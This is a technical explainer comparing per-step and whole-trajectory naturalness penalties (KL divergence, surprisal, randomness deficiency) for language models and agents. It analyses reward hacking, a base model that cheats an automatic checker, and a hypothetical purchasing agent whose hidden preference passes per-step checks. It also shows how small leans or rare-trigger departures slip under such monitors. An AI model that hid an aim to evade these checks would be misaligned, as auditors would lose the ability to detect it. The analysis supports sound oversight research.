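# Per-step versus whole-trajectory naturalness in sequence-generating models

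## Sequence models and penalties for unnatural output

A naturalness penalty discourages a machine-learning model from producing output that a trusted source would rarely produce. The source may be a body of human writing, a record of how people carry out a task, or an earlier version of the same model. Engineers mostly apply these penalties to language models and agents, which produce text or actions piece by piece. The penalty can apply to each piece, given what came before it, or to the finished whole, and the same output can count as natural by one measure and unnatural by the other.

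### How a model produces a sequence

An autoregressive model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Everything written so far is the prefix. Given the prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write for a model ρ and tokens x₀, x₁ and so on as

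ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ρ(x₀) × ρ(x₁ | x₀) × … × ρ(xₙ₋₁ | x₀ … xₙ₋₂)

where the bar means "given". If the model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the three together have probability 1/64. A prompt fixes the beginning of the text, and the model supplies the rest.

An agent runs the same loop, except that some of the model's output is an action, such as a search query or a command to a computer, and something outside the model replies. The reply, such as a page of results or an error message, is an observation. It joins the prefix, and the model then chooses its next action. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Researchers also call a language model in training a policy.

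A step is one unit of output that the penalty scores separately, such as a token, a message or an action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, together with any observations that arrive between them. An agent that books a flight might take forty actions and write several thousand tokens, so the number of steps in its trajectory depends on which unit the penalty scores.

### Surprisal, the reference distribution and KL divergence

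The reference distribution is the trusted distribution that defines "natural". When it is used to choose actions, it is also called the base policy. Suppose that after the prefix "She put the kettle on the", the reference distribution gives "stove" a probability of 1/2, "hob" 1/4, "table" 1/8 and "floor" 1/8.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference assigns to a step or a sequence. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so "stove" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "floor" has 3 bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, so the same two words have surprisals of 0.69 and 2.08 nats.

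Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares a whole policy with the reference. It is the logarithm of the policy's probability for an output divided by the reference's, averaged over outputs according to how often the policy produces them. A policy that writes "stove" three quarters of the time and "hob" one quarter has a KL divergence of 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(1), or about 0.44 bits. A policy that always writes "floor" has a divergence of 3 bits.

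KL divergence and average surprisal are easy to confuse because they are equal for a policy that always gives the same answer, but they generally differ. A policy that copies the reference exactly has a KL divergence of zero, yet the average surprisal of its output is 1.75 bits because it sometimes writes "table" or "floor". A policy that always writes "stove" has a lower average surprisal and a higher KL divergence, both 1 bit. It never writes anything unusual, but its lack of variety is a departure from the reference that raises its KL divergence and not its average surprisal.

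### What the penalties are meant to block

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train a language model on human judgments of its text. People compared samples, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which sample they would choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy π to raise the predicted score, minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score and ρ the language model before this training. β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for departing from ρ. If training has made a response 100 times as probable as it was under ρ, the logarithm is 4.6 nats and the reward falls by 4.6β. Averaged over the policy's own output, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence of the policy from ρ. Such penalties remain common in language-model training, though some recent projects omit them,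 as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model is only reliable on text similar to the text it learned from. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give this reason in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and add that the penalty keeps the policy exploring instead of settling on a single kind of answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, emphasize variety more. They point out that maximizing reward alone leads to a policy that produces only the highest-scoring sequence, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The reference model also has qualities that the reward leaves out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists fluency and instruction-following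 among them. In some experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, people judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

Stiennon and colleagues showed that too weak a penalty can make a model's output worse. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a range of values for β, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. An over-optimized policy produced repetitive summaries that were close to gibberish. Its summaries of a post about taking up gymnastics and another about a landlord who would not repair a fridge both contained the phrase "stubbornly postponees", a triple question mark and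 the word "pls". The problem persists in newer models. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that leading reward models can score some gibberish above reference answers from GPT-5, although random tokens score low.

People can easily recognize gibberish, but a policy can also produce sensible-looking output while exploiting a proxy reward, a measurable reward that only approximates what the designers want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, described an example in *New paper* (2015) of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. Its designers measured profit but forgot to measure market stability, so the system has no incentive to avoid causing a crash. Human traders seldom try to crash a market, so a reference built from their behaviour would give a low probability to a strategy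 that does so, even though nobody had thought to forbid it.

That protection can fail if a strategy that exploits the reward is common in the reference or scores well enough to outweigh the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a KL penalty at four different strengths failed to stop policies from exploiting a judge model. A naturalness penalty can keep a policy to outputs for which the reward is reliable, but it cannot replace the reward, because probability under the reference is not a good measure of quality. When Stiennon and colleagues used this probability to predict which of two summaries from their trained policies people would prefer, it did no better than chance, while their reward models were right 62% of the time.

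The third target is strange plans that nobody foresaw. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, starts with a concept that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits, but so does "all odd numbers between 3 and 19", and the narrower rule is less likely to include something that wasn't intended. The entry applies the same caution to plans. If human players in a game carry a box across a room on foot, a conservative agent does too, even if it can fly. A conservative agent cooking dinner buys ingredients at a shop instead of building nanomachines to assemble the meal. The designers don't need to list the dangers in advance, because any plan sufficiently unlike the examples is penalized or sent to a human for checking.

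Keeping a system's output close to natural behaviour also limits what the system can do. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on using a model of human actions as the reference, a single sample from such a model is very unlikely to be a plan to take over the world, but also very unlikely to be a solution to a hard problem in quantum chemistry. People rarely produce either. A quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction of the reference's outputs, say the top tenth. Shrinking that fraction makes the system more capable by moving it further from the reference behaviour that justified trusting it.

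### Learning from positive examples

By mid-2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, had worked out an early version of the idea in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. In the paper's example, a hypothetical nanofactory builds objects from files that specify the position of every atom, and its task is to make a burrito. The system has files describing good burritos but no examples of bad ones. From these files it learns a probability distribution, b, over possible burritos. The factory can build only the objects in a feasible set, f.

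An obvious method is to sample from b and keep only feasible results. This sets the probability of everything outside f to zero and scales up the rest until the total is one. The scaling creates the danger. Suppose every burrito in f contains hostile nanomachines. Each has a minute probability under b, but the system must pick one, so it is certain to produce a dangerous burrito.

Taylor's remedy is to measure how much scaling was necessary. The unnaturalness of the feasible set is

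−log P_b(B ∈ f)

where B is a burrito drawn at random from b. In words, this is the surprisal of the event that an ordinary burrito happens to be one the factory can build. If half of ordinary burritos qualify, the answer is 1 bit. If one in a million does, it is about 20 bits, which Taylor still regarded as probably safe.

If the unnaturalness is k bits, no burrito is more than 2ᵏ times as probable as it was under b. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm from the system's burrito is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the expected harm from an ordinary one. At 10 bits the factor is 1,024, so an expected harm of one in a billion could rise to at most about one in a million. This bound holds without anyone specifying what the harm is.

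The same bound holds for any way of choosing burritos if k is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the new probability and the old one. KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio, whereas Taylor's measure is its maximum. For the policy that divided its choices between "stove" and "hob", the average is 0.44 bits and the maximum is 0.58.

It might seem simpler to score the burrito itself and prefer those with low surprisal. A comment beneath the post explains why this fails. Most of the information in a burrito is the random jostling of its atoms, so the burritos with the lowest surprisal would be "small, cold, crystalline ones". Ordinary burritos are individually improbable, and an object can be too probable to be normal. (The same is true of long texts, nearly all of which fall in what information theorists call the typical set.)

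Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, raised an objection that concerns the reference. Imagine that a distant burst of gamma rays has increased the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the food chain, and that all the example burritos date from that period. The system learns that burritos are radioactive. By the time it has to make one, the radiation has faded, and no feasible burrito matches b. Armstrong calls the unnaturalness infinite. (A learner of the kind Taylor had in mind never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so "enormous" would be more accurate.)

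The obvious response, giving the system more options, can lower measured unnaturalness by letting in the kind of hidden engineering that the measure was supposed to exclude. Suppose that the example burritos came in tin foil and some of it ended up in the food, so b allows for some metal. The system could then fill its burritos with nanomachines that filter out carbon-12 atoms, restoring the expected proportion of carbon-14. These burritos fit b better than ordinary burritos do, because the nanomachines correct for the bias in the examples. Adding them to the feasible set therefore lowers its measured unnaturalness.

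Taylor replied that burritos full of nanomachines would surely be very unnatural too, since the examples contained none. Armstrong agreed, but answered that b rules out every normal burrito and does not rule out the ones full of nanomachines. He conceded that a better example might exist.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two positions differ. Suppose b gives all honest low-radiation burritos a combined probability of one in a trillion, and the nanomachine burritos one in a billion. With only honest burritos available, the unnaturalness is about 40 bits. Adding the nanomachine burritos lowers it to about 30, and the system will now choose one of them 999 times in 1,000. Taylor is right that 30 bits is still a lot, and a limit of 20 would have stopped the system in both cases. But the system would then make no burritos, which gives its owners a reason to relax the limit. Once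 they do, the measure favours the nanomachine burritos. Adding options to f can only lower the measured unnaturalness, whether or not the options are safe, so a fall in it is no evidence that the system has become safer.

A reference model can have undesirable habits in practice. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the reference was a base model that sometimes cheated to satisfy an automatic checker. In one setting, training was reducing the cheating, but a stronger KL penalty cancelled that benefit by pulling the policy back towards the base model's mixture of behaviour. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only when the base model's mixture is better than what training would otherwise reach.

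### Step or trajectory

Even with a sound reference, someone has to decide what counts as one output. Stiennon and colleagues treated each token as a time step, but their reward model scored only complete summaries. Korbak and colleagues wrote their analysis in terms of complete sequences for simplicity. In Taylor's post, one output is a whole burrito, and Taylor warned that a distribution only slightly unnatural for one burrito may be very unnatural for a long series of them.

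Arbital's proposal checks individual steps. Its example is a plan to turn all available matter into pink-painted cars, and the hope is that a step such as taking apart a star would be unusual enough to trigger a check. This assumes that a dangerous plan contains at least one strange step. If a plan consists entirely of everyday steps in a combination that nobody would ever carry out, there may be no single step to flag. A penalty on the whole trajectory might catch such a plan if someone can estimate how unusual the trajectory is, but it might also forbid many harmless new plans.

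## How the scores of single steps combine

The surprisal of a whole trajectory is the sum of the surprisals of its steps. This follows from the product formula for a sequence's probability, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. For a reference ρ and a sequence of n steps,

−log ρ(y₁ … yₙ) = −log ρ(y₁) − log ρ(y₂ | y₁) − … − log ρ(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The surprisal of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so three tokens with surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits have a total surprisal of 6 bits. This chain rule for likelihood is exact even when the steps depend on each other, because each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it.

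### The chain rule for KL divergence

KL divergence obeys a similar rule, which Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, derive in a few lines. The log-ratio of a sequence, log [π(y) / ρ(y)], splits into one log-ratio per step, just as surprisal does. KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the policy's own output, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The term for step t depends only on that step and its prefix, so everything that comes later drops out. For a fixed prefix, averaging over the next step gives the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for that step. Call it Dₜ. Then

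KL(π ‖ ρ) = E_π [D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ]

where the left side is the divergence of the policy π from the reference ρ over whole trajectories, and E_π is an average over the trajectories that π produces.

The total depends on whose trajectories the per-step scores are averaged over. Suppose a reference agent opens with a web search 99% of the time and with a shell command 1% of the time, while a trained policy does each half the time. After a search, the two behave alike. After a command, the policy always deletes a log file, which the reference does one time in ten. The first step contributes 1.61 nats. The second contributes 2.30 nats after a command and nothing after a search, so it averages 1.15 over the policy's own runs, and the total is 2.77. Averaging the second step over the reference's runs would give 0.02 nats instead of 1.15, because only 1% of those runs open with a command, and would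 miss most of the difference in the policy's later behaviour.

A change at one step therefore affects the total both through the divergence at that step and through the prefixes from which later steps start, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. The order of the arguments determines which model the prefixes come from. In KL(ρ ‖ π), the divergence of the reference from the policy, they come from the reference.

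An agent's trajectory also contains observations. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) writes its probability as a product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its factors cancel in the ratio of policy to reference, and only the actions contribute to the KL divergence. These factors don't cancel in surprisal, so an odd error message raises the surprisal of the complete record even if the agent did nothing unusual, unless the penalty scores only actions.

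The total doesn't depend on how finely the output is divided. If an action is a message of several tokens, the divergence over messages equals the divergence over actions plus the average divergence in how the two models word a given action, according to *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026). The probabilities have to include the end marker, since stopping is also a choice. Later steps must also count in full. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that penalising each token's KL is equivalent to penalising the KL of the complete text when there is no discounting, which gives later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a divergence at step 500 would count for less than 1% of its value.

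### A thousand forks

If the step scores add up exactly to the trajectory's score, it is puzzling that a penalty on steps and a penalty on trajectories could give different results.

For example, a purchasing agent might place 1,000 orders, choosing between two suppliers each time. The reference, a model of human buyers, chooses each supplier with probability 0.5, regardless of its earlier choices. In every pair, one supplier secretly belongs to the same conglomerate, and a trained policy always orders from that supplier.

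A floor on the probability of each step excludes none of these orders. If the floor is 0.01, every order's probability is 50 times the floor. The mean surprisal is 0.693 nats (ln 2), which is also the reference's entropy per order, the average surprisal of its own choices. By this measure the policy looks exactly like a human buyer. Summing the surprisals instead gives 693 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹. Every other path through the forks has the same probability, including any path an honest buyer would produce by tossing a coin for each order, so the low total probability is not evidence against the policy.

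KL divergence, by contrast, is log(1/0.5), or 0.693 nats, at each fork, because the policy gives probability 1 to a choice that has probability 0.5 under the reference. Over 1,000 orders it adds up to 693 nats.

This equals the total surprisal only because the policy is deterministic. The general relation, which Zucchet and Linderman use, is

KL divergence = average surprisal under the reference − entropy of the policy

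For the reference itself, this is 693 − 693 = 0. For the purchasing policy, it is 693 − 0 = 693. The average surprisal is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the entropy, which a score based only on the reference's probabilities leaves out. Perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal and a common measure of how predictable a text is, has the same limitation. *SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits perplexity into two factors, one for the entropy of the source and one for its KL divergence from the scoring model. At each fork, these factors are 2 and 1 for the reference and 1 and 2 for the purchasing policy, so the perplexity is 2 in both cases.

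Evenly split forks are the extreme case. Suppose instead that the reference splits 60/40 at each fork, and that the conglomerate owns the more popular supplier half the time. The policy's mean surprisal would be 0.714 nats per order, compared with an entropy of 0.673. Over 1,000 orders the gap would be 41 nats, several times the ordinary variation between honest runs. A hidden preference can show up in surprisal when it leads to less likely choices more often than chance would. It is completely hidden only when the alternatives are equally likely or the policy balances them.

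KL divergence doesn't detect the hidden aim either. A policy that always chose the supplier whose name came first in the alphabet would also score 693 nats. The divergence shows only that something other than the reference's coin toss is determining the choices.

### One output or the policy behind it

Half of the puzzle comes from comparing surprisal, which scores a single output, with KL divergence, which scores the policy that produced it. The chain rule for likelihood adds up surprisal across steps, and the chain rule for KL adds up KL divergence across steps, but neither rule converts one score into the other.

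In practice, engineers estimate the divergence from samples, because there are too many possible sequences to average over. The simplest estimate in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds up the log-ratios of the tokens in one sequence the policy generated. A single estimate can be far from the average. For the agent that sometimes deletes a log file, the true divergence is 2.77 nats, but a run that opens with a search gives −0.68 and a run that opens with a command gives 6.21. For the purchasing policy, a single run gives the exact divergence, 693 nats, because every run is the same.

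This calculation needs both the policy's probabilities and the reference's, which are available during training. An auditor who has only the reference and a list of 1,000 orders can calculate only the surprisal. A second run with the same pairs of suppliers would help a great deal, because the policy would repeat all 1,000 choices, while an honest buyer would have one chance in 10³⁰¹ of doing so. The auditor could also count orders by owner, but would first have to suspect that ownership mattered.

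Text watermarking offers a real counterpart. A company can make its model's output recognizable by using a secret key to determine the choices the model would otherwise make at random. In a distortion-free scheme, each possible text has its usual probability when averaged over all keys. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) explains that, to anyone without the key, a single sample from such a scheme is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary output. *CertMark* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind and reuses one key in its experiments. With the key fixed, generation is deterministic, so the same prompt and hidden message always produce the same text, even though each text looks like an ordinary sample from the model.

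Averaged over keys, this generator's output distribution matches the model's, so the KL divergence is zero, but with the key fixed, the divergence equals the full surprisal of the text. Kim and colleagues argue that security has to hold for the key actually in use, because a guarantee that averages over keys can hide large deviations under each one. The same applies to a naturalness penalty. If the purchasing policy used a secret random number to favour a different conglomerate in each run, its orders could match the reference on average, and the penalty would capture this favouritism only if it were calculated with that number fixed.

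Kim and colleagues also prove that if the generator's next-token probabilities match the model's exactly for every key and every message, the text can't carry a message. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's probabilities at each fork are exactly 0.5 regardless of who owns the suppliers, ownership can't influence its orders. Any steering must produce divergence at some step, provided the calculation conditions on whatever the policy responds to.

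### Ceilings, averages and totals

The chain rules apply to sums, but many per-step penalties don't use a sum. A floor on probability, for example, depends only on the least likely step. It is equivalent to a ceiling on the maximum surprisal, so a floor of 0.01 is a ceiling of 4.6 nats. The trajectory's total surprisal can't be recovered from that maximum.

Scoring the policy at each step solves only part of the problem. A ceiling of 0.5 nats on each step's KL divergence would stop the policy that always favours the conglomerate. But even a ceiling of 0.025 would allow a policy that favours it 60% of the time, which diverges by 0.020 nats per order. Over 1,000 orders, that adds up to 20 nats, and the conglomerate gets about 600 orders. Under the reference, it would get about 500, with a standard deviation of 16.

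A mean has the opposite weakness, since one drastic step barely changes it over a long trajectory. If one order in the thousand has a probability of one in a million under the reference, its surprisal is 13.8 nats and a floor rejects it, but the mean surprisal rises only from 0.693 to 0.706. The mean also depends on what counts as a step. If each order takes 20 tokens to write and the policy departs from the reference only in its choice of supplier, the total is 693 nats whether one scores orders or tokens, but the mean falls from 0.693 nats per order to 0.035 per token.

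The summed KL divergence can be used as a penalty or as a limit. Ziegler and colleagues use it as a penalty, reducing the reward by β times the divergence. With a β of 0.01, the purchasing policy loses 6.93 units of reward, and training will still favour it if its hidden preference adds more than that. Under a limit of 10 nats, the policy could fully determine at most 14 of its 1,000 forks, however large the reward.

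| Rule | What it blocks | What it lets through | The policy that always favours the conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on each step's probability (ceiling on maximum surprisal) | Any output with one very unlikely step, even a harmless one | Any combination of ordinary steps | Passes, since every step has probability 0.5 |
| Ceiling on mean surprisal | Output that is unlikely throughout | A few very unlikely steps in a long output | Passes whenever the reference does, at 0.693 nats |
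| Ceiling on total surprisal | Long outputs, however ordinary | Short outputs, including strange ones | Scores 693 nats, like every other path |
| Ceiling on each step's KL | A large departure at any step | A small departure at every step | Fails if the ceiling is below 0.693 nats |
| Ceiling on mean KL | Departures that continue through most of the trajectory | A large departure at a few steps of a long trajectory | Fails if the ceiling is below 0.693 nats |
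| Price on total KL | Departures that cost more than they earn | Any departure with a high enough reward | Pays 693β |
| Budget for total KL | Departures that add up to more than the limit, including harmless habits | Large departures at a few steps, or after rare prefixes | Fails if the budget is below 693 nats |

The last row includes rare prefixes because the total is an average over runs. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small total doesn't limit the largest divergence at a single step. The proof uses two policies that agree everywhere except after one prefix, where the divergence is 1 nat. If that prefix occurs with probability p, the total is p nats, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the maximum remains 1 nat. For example, an agent could behave normally until it received a message that arrives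 in one run in a million, then depart from the reference by 100 nats, and its expected total would be 0.0001 nats. A ceiling on each step would catch the departure if it were concentrated in one step, but only in a run where the message arrived. The maximum does loosely limit the total, which can't exceed the maximum times the number of steps.

Li and colleagues studied these rules for a different purpose. They wanted to discard training samples when the policy being trained had drifted too far from the slightly different version that generated them. The arithmetic is the same as for a comparison with a trusted reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tried limits on the maximum and the mean divergence per token. Strict limits of either kind kept training stable. Looser limits, 0.1 for the maximum and 0.002 for the mean, worked only when used together.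 They attribute this to the maximum catching outliers and the mean restraining gradual drift. They also note that a limit on the maximum rejects long responses more often, because each additional token is another chance to exceed it.

Another way to combine the rules is to limit both the departure at each token and the average departure over every prefix. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They object that a fixed limit per token allows a policy to use its full allowance at every token. A limit on the mean of a finished response doesn't solve this, since small departures later can offset large ones early on. Their method measures departures by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In one setting the limit is 0.15 for a single token and 0.015 for the running average.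 If the first token uses the full 0.15, the second may use only about 0.015. If the policy then makes no further departures, the allowance returns to 0.15 after about ten tokens. The method is also stricter with early tokens, because they influence everything that follows.

Mao and colleagues compared the rules by training models on mathematics problems and testing them on three years of a competition for American high-school students. Their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 54.8% with the running account, 49.2% with a uniform limit on each token, 49.0% with a limit on the mean of each response and 20.3% with a limit on the maximum. The rules differ in more than their form of aggregation, because those for the mean and the maximum discard whole responses, while the other two discard only the contributions of individual tokens. In a separate test on a smaller model, the running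 account also did better than limits on the maximum and the mean with the same two thresholds. The scores measure how well the models learned mathematics, and none of the experiments included a policy with a hidden aim.

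## Ordinary steps that add up to an unusual whole

The purchasing policy that always favoured one conglomerate was an extreme case, because none of its choices were random. Many policies stay closer to the reference and still produce trajectories that the reference would almost never produce. A policy can slightly favour one direction at every step, its steps can form a pattern that is no less probable than any other sequence, or they can form a rare combination too spread out for the scorer to detect. All three pass a minimum threshold on step probability, but for different reasons.

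### Small leans

Suppose the reference chooses between two options with equal probability, and a policy picks one of them 55% of the time. The KL divergence per step is

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5) = 0.0524 − 0.0474 = 0.0050 nats

Any per-step ceiling that allows the 60% lean in the purchasing example also allows this 55% lean. But over 1,000 steps, the policy picks the favoured option about 550 times instead of 500, an excess of about 3.2 standard deviations. Fewer than one in 1,000 runs without the lean would reach 550.

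A policy that picks one of two options 51% of the time, instead of 50%, diverges by only 0.0002 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, its expected excess is 10 picks, or 0.6 standard deviations, which is well within ordinary variation. The excess reaches 3.2 standard deviations only after about 25,000 steps.

In general, if the policy picks its favourite with probability 0.5 + ε, the expected excess after n steps is εn and the standard deviation is √n/2, so the excess is 2ε√n standard deviations. The number of steps needed to reach a given level of evidence is therefore proportional to 1/ε². If ε is one fifth as large, detection takes 25 times as many steps. The total KL divergence is about 2ε²n nats, which is half the square of the number of standard deviations, so it comes to 5 nats in both examples.

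A cleverer test would not get around this rule, because the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis, already has the lowest possible average error. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives the standard result that, when two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the number of samples needed is proportional to log(1/error) divided by the squared Hellinger divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a small lean, the squared divergence is about ε²/2. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (Kazemi and Jog, 2026) expresses the same limit as the smallest bias detectable with n coin flips, which is roughly 1/√n.

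The number of choices an auditor needs grows roughly logarithmically as the allowed error rate shrinks, so extra certainty requires fairly few additional choices. Telling an unbiased policy from one that leans to 55%, with at most a 1% chance of error in either case, takes about 2,200 choices. Lowering the error rate to one in a million raises this to about 9,000.

These figures assume that the reference's choices are independent and that the auditor knows which option to count. An auditor who doesn't know might test 1,000 unrelated features of the options, such as price, colour or country of origin. In an honest record, about one of them would show an excess of 3.2 standard deviations by chance. The strength of the evidence against a policy therefore depends on how many patterns the auditor would have counted as suspicious.

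### Patterns that likelihood cannot detect

All runs of 1,000 fair coin flips are equally probable, including 1,000 heads in a row, just as all paths through the purchasing agent's forks are. Counting heads would show that the all-heads run is unusual, but it would miss a run that alternates perfectly between heads and tails, which has exactly 500 of each.

Both runs have a much shorter description than a list of their flips. Randomness deficiency measures this difference. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, define it for an outcome x and a distribution P as

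δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P)

where K(x | P), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x when given a description of P. In words, the deficiency is the surprisal in bits minus the length of the shortest description.

For 1,000 heads, the surprisal is 1,000 bits. A program that prints "heads" 1,000 times needs about 10 bits to specify the number 1,000, plus a small fixed amount for the instruction to repeat, so the deficiency is about 990 bits. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) makes the same calculation for 200 heads and gets a figure close to 200 − 8. If the description of P already includes the number of flips, the program does not have to specify it, and the deficiency is slightly higher. For a typical run, no program is much shorter than the list of flips, so the deficiency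 is close to zero.

Large deficiencies are rare because there are few short programs. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵐ programs are shorter than 1,000 − m bits, and each prints at most one run. So fewer than one in 2ᵐ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible runs can have a deficiency above m bits, or about one in a million when m is 20. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), the same limit applies to the probability that the deficiency exceeds m bits at any point as a sequence grows. If the deficiency were computable, an auditor could check it after every step without raising more false alarms.

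The auditor also wouldn't need to decide in advance what to look for. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the deficiency as a universal test, which detects anything that any other test in a very broad class can detect, up to a constant. In *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, Gács (2021) calls the deficiency "the extent of justified suspicion" against the distribution.

The measure also corrects for the number of patterns an auditor might try. Specifying one feature out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, more than the 7.2 bits (5 nats) of divergence that the 55% policy builds up over 1,000 steps. Even when the favourite is "heads", a program that exploits the lean has to specify the number of heads and then which run with that number occurred. For 550 heads out of 1,000, this takes about 997 bits and leaves a deficiency of only about 3. For 5,500 out of 10,000, it leaves about 66.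 Ebtekar and colleagues show that, in general, the deficiency of a long run is at least the number of flips times the KL divergence between the observed and expected frequencies, minus a term that grows logarithmically with the length.

An outcome can also be suspicious because it is too disorderly. Suppose human buyers order from their usual supplier 90% of the time, and an agent's 1,000 orders look like tosses of a fair coin. The orders have no short description, but a plain list of them takes only 1,000 bits, while their surprisal is about 1,737 bits, so the deficiency is at least 737 bits.

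Like surprisal, randomness deficiency scores a single output, not the policy that produced it. If a fair coin landed heads 1,000 times in a row, the deficiency would be about 990 bits even though the KL divergence would be zero.

No program can calculate the deficiency in general, because no program can calculate K. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string that has no description shorter than a million bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the string, far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Running every short program to see which ones print x doesn't work, since some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

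A file compressor can still give a lower bound on the deficiency. The shortest description of a sequence is at most as long as the compressed file plus the decompression program, so the deficiency is at least the number of bits saved after counting that program. Failing to compress a sequence doesn't show that its deficiency is small. A standard encryption algorithm with a 128-bit key can generate 100,000 choices that nobody knows how to distinguish from coin tosses without the key. Their deficiency is more than 90,000 bits, because a few thousand bits are enough to specify the algorithm and the key.

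The length of a description also depends on what the describer already knows. Someone with a register of company ownership can describe the purchasing policy's 1,000 orders very briefly, but perhaps no one else can.

This dependence on background knowledge matters for agents that plan. Suppose an agent types a random-looking 40-digit code into a safe and the safe opens. If codes are uniformly random under the reference, this code has a surprisal of 133 bits, like every other. The safe always opens for the correct code, so its opening has a surprisal of zero. Neither step is unusual given what came before. But anyone who knows how the safe works can describe the code briefly as "the one that opens it", so the two steps together have a deficiency of about 133 bits.

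The safe example is adapted from one by Ebtekar and colleagues that uses binary strings. They prove that if the parts come from independent mechanisms, the deficiency of the whole is the sum of the deficiencies of its parts, up to a constant. The code breaks this condition because it contains information about the lock. A planning agent routinely breaks it too, because it chooses early steps for their later effects. Adding up scores for hidden patterns in each step can therefore miss a pattern in the whole, even though surprisals always add up exactly.

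### Combinations spread over a long trajectory

A scorer that knows the reference's exact probability for every step can still miss consistent biases and patterns across steps. A scorer with a short context can miss something simpler, a combination of steps that is rare under the reference itself.

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey of methods for finding unusual data, distinguish three kinds of anomaly:

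- A point anomaly is unusual on its own, such as a card payment far larger than anything the customer normally makes.
- A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. A customer who spends $100 a week, and $1,000 in Christmas week, raises suspicion by spending $1,000 in a week in July.
- A collective anomaly is a group of data points that is unusual together, even if no single point is. In a recording of a heartbeat, a low reading is normal, but the same low reading for too long indicates a premature contraction.

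The survey's example of a collective anomaly in a computer log is a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer in succession, a sequence typical of an attack that copies data to another machine. The same events elsewhere in the log are not anomalous. According to the survey, methods for point anomalies can't be applied to such records, because the combination of events separates an attack from normal use.

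These categories depend partly on what the scorer can use. Chandola and colleagues point out that adding context can turn the detection of a collective anomaly into the detection of a contextual one. If a scorer knows that an overflow and a login have just occurred, the file transfer becomes an unusual next event. (*A Formal Approach to Anomaly Detection* adds a fourth category, a collection that is unusual compared with its context, which covers the other three as special cases.)

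Ebtekar and colleagues demonstrated this on a chain of four numbers, each equal to the previous one plus a random amount with ten decimal digits. In each run, they picked one of the random amounts and set all but one of its digits to zero. 0.7000000000 is exactly as probable as 0.7316402958, and the resulting number looks normal by itself, but it shares nearly all its digits with the number before it. Because of this overlap, an ordinary compression algorithm identified the altered step in all 100 runs. It needed very little context, since the overlap was between consecutive numbers.

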